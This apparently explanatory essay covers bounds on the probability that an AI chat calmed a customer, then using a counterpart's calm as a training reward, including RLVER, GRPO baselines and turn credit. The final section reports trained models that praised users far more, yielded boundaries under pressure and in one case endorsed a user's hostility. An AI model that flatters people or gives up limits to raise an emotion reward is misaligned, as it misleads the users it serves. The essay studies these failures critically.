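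Sorting customers by how they would respond to each option shows where the bounds come from. The table shows the two extreme mixtures of these customer types, per 100 customers, that fit the trial's results.

| How the customer would respond | AI needed least often | AI needed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Calm only with the AI | 20 | 50 |
| Calm either way | 50 | 20 |
| Calm only without the AI | 0 | 30 |
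| Angry either way | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, 70 customers calm down with the AI and 50 without it, so the trial would give the same result. But in the first column only 20 of the 70 who calm down with the AI needed it, while in the second 50 did. The second column also has 30 customers whom the AI kept angry.

A larger trial wouldn't show which column is closer to the truth. With 200 customers in each arm, sampling error would put the lower bound anywhere from about 16 to 39 percent and the upper bound from about 60 to 84 percent. With a million in each arm, the bounds would settle at 29 and 71 percent. Adding more customers wouldn't narrow that gap, because each customer either has the chat or waits, and we never see whether the same person would calm down both ways. Having one customer chat today and wait next week wouldn't solve this, because next week she will have a different grievance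 and perhaps a different mood.

### Assuming that the AI never keeps anyone angry

The range shrinks to a single value if we assume the AI never prevents anyone from calming down. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. It rules out customers who would calm down only without the AI, which leaves the first column of the table and a PN of 29 percent.

Assuming the AI is harmless gives it the least credit for a calm customer, because the trial fixes the difference between the arms at 20 customers per 100. If the AI keeps five people angry who would otherwise have calmed down, it must have calmed 25 others to produce that difference, and PN rises to 25/70, or 36 percent.

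Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, warn that data can sometimes refute monotonicity but can't normally confirm it. If fewer people calmed down with the AI than without it, the assumption would be false. If more people calmed down with the AI, the assumption could be true, but the AI could also have helped many people and antagonised a few. The assumption is hard to believe for chatbots. Some Reddit users in Foote and colleagues' first wave became defensive or found the chatbot condescending, and some customers very likely react that way to automated apologies.

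### Splitting customers by temperament

Information about customers can narrow the range without such an assumption. Suppose the company gave every customer a temperament questionnaire before the trial and found that half were easygoing and half were hot-tempered. The overall rates are still 70 and 50 percent.

| Customers | Calm with the AI | Calm without it | PN for a calm customer |
|---|---|---|---|
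| Easygoing | 95% | 85% | 11–16% |
| Hot-tempered | 45% | 15% | 67–100% |
| Temperament known in the trial but not for this customer | 70% | 50% | 29–43% |
| Temperament not known at all | 70% | 50% | 29–71% |

Only 15 in 100 easygoing customers stay angry without the AI, so at most 15 of the 95 who calm down with it (16 percent) needed it. Among hot-tempered customers, only 15 in 100 calm down without the AI, so at least 30 of the 45 who calm down with it needed it. The AI is therefore probably not the reason an easygoing customer calmed down, but it probably is for a hot-tempered customer, even though easygoing customers calm down more than twice as often.

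The questionnaire helps even if our customer never filled it in. Out of 100 customers, at most 7.5 easygoing and 22.5 hot-tempered ones can be people who calm down only with the AI. That is at most 30 of the 70 calm customers, so the upper bound falls from 71 to 43 percent. Before the split, the company could not say whether the AI was probably necessary, but it can now say that a calm customer of unknown temperament would probably have calmed down without it.

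The lower bound stays at 29 percent because the AI helps both groups on average. It would rise if the AI helped one group and harmed the other. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, aspirin raises the recovery rate from 12 to 60 percent in half of patients and lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in the other half. For someone who took aspirin and recovered, taking the split into account raises the lower bound from 50 to 67 percent, even if nobody knows which half the person belongs to.

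Knowing how a treatment works can lower the upper bound too. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a range of 60 to 100 percent narrows to 60 to 76 percent because the treatment acts entirely through one intermediate step that the researchers recorded. This would be harder to arrange for a chat, because the AI might calm customers in more than one way, such as by making them feel heard or by finding a missing parcel.

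### Do group rates apply to one person?

Dawid and colleagues object that evidence about groups is at best indirectly relevant to an individual case. They illustrate this with Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30 percent of people recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. If Ann resembles the people in the trial and is deciding whether to take aspirin, these two rates are all she needs. If she has already taken it and recovered, she still doesn't know whether the aspirin caused her recovery. Based on the trial, the probability that it did is between 60 and 100 percent, and no trial of this kind can determine it exactly.

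Likewise, the parcel company can use the rates of 70 and 50 percent to decide whether to offer the AI to the next customer, but it can't tell from them whether the AI calmed the last one.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid have argued for more than two decades about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Dawid once dismissed them as metaphysical. In *A Note on Causes of Effects* (2014), Pearl recalls challenging him to express the question "Is it because I took aspirin?" without them. The two sides have moved closer on this point. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio still consider counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting what a treatment will do, but accept that questions about a single past case require them.

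Tian and Pearl still differ from Dawid and Musio on how definite the missing outcome is. Tian and Pearl define it by taking a model of the situation and changing only the cause, keeping all the background conditions the same. Dawid and Musio reply that deciding what to keep the same is a matter of imagination rather than science. For example, if a neighbour rang during the chat and cheered the customer up, we have to decide whether the neighbour also rings in the imagined world without the AI.

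The choice can change the answer considerably. If we keep only temperament the same and redraw everything else at random, a hot-tempered customer who calmed down with the AI would have had a 15 percent chance of calming down without it, so PN is 85 percent. PN is 15 percent for an easygoing customer and 38 percent for a customer of unknown temperament. If we instead assume that the AI never keeps anyone angry who would otherwise have calmed down, the figures are 67, 11 and 29 percent. The trial results are the same in both cases, and all six figures fall within the bounds in the table. The dispute is therefore a good reason to distrust a single precise figure, but it doesn't undermine the bounds.

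A harder problem is deciding which group the customer belongs to. Pearl says that PN is always relative to a group of people who are interchangeable with the person, given everything known about the case. Dawid, in a passage quoted by *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), says that rates among similar people can be extremely helpful. But he doubts that they can ever give an unassailable definition of one person's risk, because there are many ways to choose who counts as similar.

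The parcel company would face this problem with its hot-tempered customers. Suppose half of them have a complaint the AI can resolve, and 80 percent of that half calm down with the AI and 10 percent without it. The other half have a complaint it can't resolve, and 10 percent of them calm down with the AI and 20 percent without it. The averages are still 45 and 15 percent. But PN is at least 88 percent for a customer in the first half who calmed down, while it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent for one in the second half.

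So "at least 67 percent" is correct for someone who knows only that the customer is hot-tempered, but it may not hold for someone who knows more about her. The figure is still meaningful, but the company should state which facts about the customer the figure takes into account. The company can't keep dividing customers into narrower groups indefinitely, because the groups eventually become too small to give reliable rates.

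### Customers who chose the AI

The bounds also assume that the customer resembles the people in the trial, which may not be true of a customer who chose the AI. Ann's decision to take aspirin could suggest that her headache was unusually bad. Similarly, a customer who chooses a chatbot may be less angry than one who insists on a human.

Tian and Pearl handle this by combining a trial with records of what people do when they choose for themselves. Suppose that outside the trial half the customers choose the AI, and 80 percent of them calm down. The other half choose to wait, and 40 percent of them calm down. The trial showed that 50 percent of all customers would calm down without the AI. Since only 40 percent of those who chose to wait calm down, 60 percent of those who chose the AI would have calmed down without it. With the AI, 80 percent of them did, so their PN lies between 25 and 50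 percent.

Combining the two kinds of data can greatly change the conclusion. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the trial alone gives a lower bound on PN of only 12.5 percent. When patients chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not take it. Because those who did not take it were half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 in 1,000 overall, which is every death the trial predicts if nobody takes the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN is 100 percent. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data will rarely be so decisive, but a company with both a trial and ordinary logs could use the same method.

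### A fair statement about one transcript

For a hot-tempered customer in the trial, the company might fairly say, "In our trial, 45 percent of hot-tempered customers were calm after ten minutes with the AI, compared with 15 percent after ten minutes of waiting. If this customer is typical of them, there is at least a two-in-three chance that she would still have been angry after waiting." For an easygoing customer, it should say that there is at least an 84 percent chance that she would have calmed down anyway. If the company doesn't know the customer's temperament, it should say that the chance she would still have been angry after waiting is between 29 and 43 percent. It should not give the midpoint instead, because the trial provides no evidence that the midpoint is more likely than any other value in the range.

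The statement has to specify the alternative, here ten minutes of waiting, and define calm, since a cutoff of 3 on the anger scale would change the rates and the bounds. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) extends the bounds to outcomes with more than two levels. This would suit an anger scale better than a cutoff, but the result is generally still a range.

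A statement about one customer should call the AI a cause of her calming, not the only cause. Dawid and colleagues point out that several causes can each have been necessary, so their probabilities of necessity (PN) can add up to more than 100 percent. The customer might have stayed angry without the AI, and she might also have stayed angry if her parcel had not turned up during the chat. For the same reason, a PN of 67 percent does not mean that the AI deserves 67 percent of the credit for her four-point fall in anger. A training reward for each calm ending would not measure PN.

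For its estimate, the company can use the customer's first message to compare her with similar people, because she wrote it before the AI replied. Her later messages need more care, because the AI may have influenced them. If she became polite halfway through and the company therefore classified her as easygoing, it might put her in the 11–16 percent group even though the AI had made her polite. If she ends by writing that the AI really helped, she is reporting how she feels about the chat, but she didn't see how the ten-minute wait would have gone either.

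## Using a counterpart's calm as a training reward

Developers can train an AI system by rewarding it when the people it talks to end up calm. Nobody can say for certain whether the AI calmed a particular customer, but for training, developers only need to know whether one reply leaves people calmer on average than another would have. Under the right conditions, the calming that would have happened anyway cancels out in that comparison.

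### Training on a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a description of the user's character, situation, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After each message from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3 estimated how the message would make the user feel, updated an emotion score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and wrote the user's reply. A conversation ended when the user's emotional goal was met, when the score reached zero, or after ten turns. The reward was the final score divided by 100. The training algorithm then made messages from high-scoring conversations more likely, and the cycle repeated across 500 scenarios.

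Wang and colleagues compared two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. They also trained versions that write out their reasoning before each reply. The table shows the results on separate test scenarios.

| Version of the model | Average final emotion score | Conversations ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% |
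| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, scored 82.4. Every version talked to the same kind of simulated user, so users cooling off on their own cannot explain the rise from 13.3 to 79.2. The rise shows the effect of the model's policy on simulated people. It is less clear that PPO with reasoning is better than GRPO with reasoning, because GRPO reached 83.8 and PPO 79.7 on 30 randomly chosen test scenarios that Wang and colleagues used to track progress during training.

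Several projects in 2026 have built on this training loop. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated RLVER's method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model's average score rose from 53.9 to between 70.0 and 73.8 in three separate training runs, so the original result was repeatable. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for judging replies by criteria that change during a conversation, since someone may need reassurance at first and practical advice later.

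### Why shared cooling-off cancels out

Algorithms like these follow a policy gradient. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's next reply, and π_θ(y | x) the probability of that reply, where θ stands for the model's weights. If R is the reward, the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward fastest is

∇J = E[R · ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

The term ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes reply y more likely. The algorithm samples replies from the model and raises each one's probability in proportion to its reward.

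This looks as if it would credit the model for natural cooling-off, because a customer who was going to calm down anyway produces a reward whatever the model writes. Developers usually subtract a reward baseline, b, a reference value for the reward. It need not equal the counterfactual baseline, and it can be any number that does not depend on the reply. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, because

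E[b · ∇log π_θ(y | x)] = b · Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)
= b · ∇Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so no change in the model's weights can raise them all. For the same reason, if a counterpart would calm down by the same amount after any reply, that calming adds a fixed amount to every reward and doesn't affect, on average, how training changes the weights.

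The amount can also vary from person to person. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, require only that b be independent of the reply once we know x. This condition covers regression to the mean and temperament as well as cooling-off. Temperament qualifies because an AI that sees only text cannot adapt its reply to a temperament that the text does not reveal.

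Suppose the parcel company's AI answers half of complaints with an apology and half with an explanation. Anger falls by 4 points after an apology and by 3 after an explanation, but it would have fallen by 3 points anyway. Suppose also that raising a single weight makes apologies more likely. Training raises that weight by half the reward after each apology and lowers it by half the reward after each explanation.

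| Reward | Push after an apology | Push after an explanation | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fall in anger | +2 | −1.5 | +0.25 |
| Fall minus 3 points of cooling-off | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Fall minus the average fall of 3.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average push is the same in every row, but the noise differs. With the first reward, it would take 49 conversations to reduce the random error in the average to the size of the push. With the third, every conversation pushes by exactly the average amount. The third row subtracts the expected reward, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives as the choice that minimizes noise.

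An inaccurate forecast therefore does much less harm as a reward baseline, where it would only remove less noise, than in the evaluation of a chatbot, where a wrong correlation between readings changed the AI's estimated contribution. Rewarding the final score, as in RLVER, also has the same effect on average as rewarding the change from the starting score, because the starting score is fixed before the AI replies.

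This assumes that the model learns from its own fresh conversations and that the developer counts all of them, including those people abandon. In practice, a slightly different copy of the model often generates the conversations. Developers correct for this by reweighting the replies, as analysts of old logs do, but they often cap the weights so that a few replies don't dominate. Han and Hu show that capping prevents the cancellation.

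In the parcel example, suppose the older copy apologised half the time and the current model would apologise 80 percent of the time. The weights are 1.6 for apologies (80 divided by 50) and 0.4 for explanations, and typical limits change them to 1.2 and 0.8. The average push from the whole fall in anger is then −0.48, so training would make the better reply rarer. Subtracting the average fall first changes the push to +0.22, which would make the better reply more common. If the developer does not subtract shared cooling-off, it can therefore bias a real training system. When the system weights a reply word by word, Han and Hu find that subtracting the average reward is generally not enough, and they also centre the gradient term.

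### Several attempts at the same conversation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the expected reward by running several conversations from the same start and averaging their rewards. Suppose four attempts with one simulated customer lower her anger by 5, 4, 3 and 2 points. The average is 3.5, so the attempts get credits of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If she were more easygoing and each drop were two points larger, the average would also rise by two points and the credits would be the same.

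The average includes the attempt being scored, so it is not quite independent of the reply. Leaving that attempt out would compare the first fall, 5, with an average of 3 and give a credit of +2. GRPO's +1.5 is three-quarters of this, and the ratio is the same for every attempt. Han and Hu show that, with G attempts, using the full average only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

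Standard GRPO also divides the credits by their standard deviation within the group, which can distort the result. Suppose furious and mild customers are equally common and open with the same message. An apology leaves the furious customers' anger at 5 instead of 8, but the mild customers find it excessive, so their anger ends at 3 instead of 2. On average, apologising lowers anger by one point. But if half the attempts in each group contain an apology, the division turns the three-point benefit and the one-point harm into equal updates in opposite directions, which cancel.

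Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the differences between nearly identical outcomes. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore set a minimum for the divisor. Their trained model scored 22.4 with the minimum and 14.4 without it, on a scale where 0 is the simulated user's starting state and 100 is a realistic good outcome.

Wei and colleagues keep both the scenario and the simulated user's manner fixed within each group, so that differences between users aren't mistaken for differences between replies. They also train the model more often with users for whom about half its attempts succeed. Users who always or never calm down produce nearly equal rewards whatever the model writes, so it learns little from them. With this change, the average score rose to 79.2, compared with 72.0 for RLVER's method on the same model. Wang and colleagues had already found that training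 with harder users can lead to worse results. A model trained on more demanding and reserved users scored 44.7 with such users, while one trained on the ordinary simulator scored 59.6.

A real customer cannot repeat the conversation, because she would remember the first attempt and have had more time to cool off. The company can still subtract the average for other customers, or a forecast based on her starting score and first message. This causes no bias if the replies come from the model being trained, but it leaves much more noise than comparing her with herself would. For example, if starting and final anger correlate at 0.5, the best forecast from the starting score removes only a quarter of the variance in final anger.

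### Calm endings from easy people

A simpler way to train on calm is to keep the conversations that ended most calmly and teach the model to imitate them. If the company did this with the furious and mild customers above, keeping chats that ended at 2 or below, it would keep only those with mild customers who received an explanation. The model would learn never to apologise, even though apologies lower anger on average. The bias comes from holding different people to the same cutoff, which ignores a furious customer's fall from 8 to 5. It does not come from who received which reply, because the AI chose its replies at random.

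In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) show how much outcomes can depend on the counterpart. They based a prompt on Nonviolent Communication, a method of resolving conflict by attending to feelings and needs and avoiding blame. The prompt tells an AI to acknowledge emotions, avoid guessing at people's motives and ask questions before giving advice. They compared it with an ordinary prompt in five-turn conversations about conflicts at work, at home and in the community.

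Three language models of different sizes, given the same instructions, played the users. Sun and colleagues labelled them low, medium and high resistance because the larger ones persisted more in their initial grievance. The table shows results with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and 500 conversations for each combination of user and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each user had escalated, stayed the same or calmed down.

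| Simulated user | Escalated, ordinary prompt | Escalated, Nonviolent Communication | Calmed, ordinary prompt | Calmed, Nonviolent Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resistance | 2.8% | 2.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Medium resistance | 32.6% | 26.0% | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| High resistance | 75.6% | 66.6% | 20.4% | 26.2% |

With high-resistance users, the new prompt reduced escalation from 75.6 to 66.6 percent. If we treat the conversations as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. Under DeepSeek-V3, the study's main judge, the rates were lower, at 64.4 and 56.4 percent, but the gap was similar. Changing the user had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, escalation was 73 points higher with high-resistance users than with low-resistance users. The three simulators may differ in more than resistance, so they are only a rough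 stand-in for temperament.

If a company used the ordinary prompt with equal numbers of the three types of user and kept the conversations in which the user calmed down, 52 percent of those would involve low-resistance users and 11 percent high-resistance ones. A model trained on them would mostly imitate conversations with people who calm down almost regardless of what it writes.

When prompts are tested on different mixes of people, the worse prompt can score higher. Suppose a company sends 1,000 chats to each prompt, but the ordinary prompt gets 80 percent low-resistance customers and 20 percent high-resistance ones, while the Nonviolent Communication prompt gets the opposite mix. At the rates in the table, 806 customers would calm down with the ordinary prompt and 403 with the other. The ordinary prompt would account for two-thirds of the calm conversations despite doing worse with both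 kinds of customer. The same selection bias affected comparisons between crisis counsellors. Assigning customers to prompts at random would prevent it.

Learning a reward model from logs can introduce the same bias less visibly. A reward model predicts how good a reply is, and developers can use its predictions to train an AI when they have no direct score. *Echo-N1* (2025), for example, describes training a companion chatbot with learned rewards for empathy and a humanlike style. Suppose the parcel company trains a reward model to predict whether customers will end up calm. In its logs, the AI wrote "Happy to help!" to friendly customers, 90 percent of whom ended up calm, and "I understand your frustration" to hostile ones, 30 percent of whom did.

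Even if swapping the two replies would change nothing, a reward model whose only input is the reply will score them at about 0.9 and 0.3. Training the AI on these scores would teach it to write "Happy to help!" to furious people. A reward baseline cannot correct this, because subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the 0.6 gap. The scores partly reflect the customers' temperament, so the reward contains an error that depends on the reply, which the two-line proof does not cover. Adding the customer's message as an input helps only if the logs include some hostile customers who got the cheerful reply.

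### Dividing the reward among turns

A single reward at the end gives every message in the conversation the same credit, including any that made things worse. If a₀ is the starting score for anger and a_T the final one, the total change splits exactly into changes at each turn:

a₀ − a_T = (a₀ − a₁) + (a₁ − a₂) + … + (a_{T−1} − a_T).

A developer can use these changes as separate rewards that sum to the total, but that does not make the division fair. In the parcel chat, an apology got no credit even though it may have worked slowly.

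*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why the change in a counterpart's calm is a better reward for a single turn than the level. If a rude reply raises a contented customer's anger from 2 to 3, she is still calmer than a furious customer whose anger a good reply has lowered from 9 to 7, so rewarding the level would favour the rude reply.

They also point out a limit of group comparisons. Repeated attempts start from the same message, but by the third turn the model is replying to a different history in each one. Their method therefore credits each reply with a mixture of the immediate change and the sum of later changes. On an emotional support benchmark, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 68.9 to 84.2, while GRPO raised it to 73.6.

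The later changes matter when a message works slowly. Adding up all the changes from turn t onwards gives a_{t−1} − a_T, the anger just before the reply minus the final anger. Since a_{t−1} is fixed before the AI replies, it acts as a reward baseline, and on average this credit has the same effect as rewarding the final score. Putting extra weight on the immediate change reduces noise but favours messages that work quickly.

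Zhu and colleagues' method also relies on immediate changes. Their simulator updates the user's negative emotion and attitude to the AI after every reply. They reward each reply for that turn's improvement minus the conversation's average per turn, which moves credit between turns without changing the total. Training with this rule raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. The score reached only −4.9 without the turn-level rewards and +10.0 without subtracting the average. For the parcel chat, this rule would still favour the closing courtesy over the apology. The simulator reacts to each reply at once, so slow effects may matter less in its conversations than in real ones.

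PPO can handle slow effects with a learned value function, which estimates the expected final reward from the conversation so far. In the parcel chat, suppose it predicts at the start that the customer's final anger will be 6, then predicts 5 after the apology and her response, and 4.5 after the question, and she finishes at 4. The apology gets one point of credit, although her anger had not yet changed, and the question and the courtesy get half a point each. The initial forecast already included the other two points of her four-point fall, so no message gets credit for them.

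These forecasts are hard to learn, however. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a value function as unstable and computationally demanding, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its errors can accumulate over long conversations. A bad forecast made before a reply only adds noise, but this method also uses the forecast made after the reply, and an error in that forecast can cause training to reward the wrong message.

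### How many conversations a small improvement takes

Noise that cancels on average can still mislead a company with few conversations. Suppose one policy calms 50 percent of customers and another calms 55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a randomized trial needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

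conversations per arm. With only 100 per arm, the better policy would look worse about a quarter of the time.

Simulating conversations in these numbers is affordable, but even the 500 per arm that Sun and colleagues used would reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more when the rates are close to 50 percent. Training does not need this certainty at every update, because small changes add up. But a company that trains on a few hundred live chats could easily reinforce whichever replies happened to go to easygoing customers.

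### Giving in, and calming the wrong people

Even a correctly attributed reward can teach an AI to give in. If the parcel company's AI refunds every angry customer in full, a randomized trial may well show that the refunds calm them. The reward would correctly attribute their calm to the refunds but leave out the cost, which the company would have to count separately.

Zhu and colleagues include "Defense" scenarios, in which a user presses the AI to abandon a boundary it should keep. All 15 models they tested left the simulated user in a worse state than at the start. But the score measures only the user's emotion and attitude, so it would not directly penalize a model for abandoning the boundary. In RLVER, one simulated user's hidden intention was to receive sincere praise, and the trained models came to praise users much more often. Agreeing with a user does not always improve their emotion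 score, though. In one conversation that Wei and colleagues present, a model trained with RLVER's method endorsed a user's hostility towards her partner, and her score fell from 40 to 10.

Simulated users may also calm down for different reasons from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 49.0 percent of messages were polite when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 15.3 percent for humans. If simulated users were calmer than real ones by a fixed amount, the reward baseline would remove the difference. The problem is more serious if the difference depends on the assistant's reply. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that when the assistant challenged users, the rate of pushback changed far less in its main simulator than among real users. Training on such a simulator could teach a model that challenging people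 has little downside.

Developers can partly check for this by testing the model on a simulator it did not train with. Zhu and colleagues' trained model scored 22.4 with its training simulator, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and 16.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so most of the improvement carried over. But both simulators are language models and may make the same mistakes about what calms people. A randomized trial with real counterparts would test that directly.
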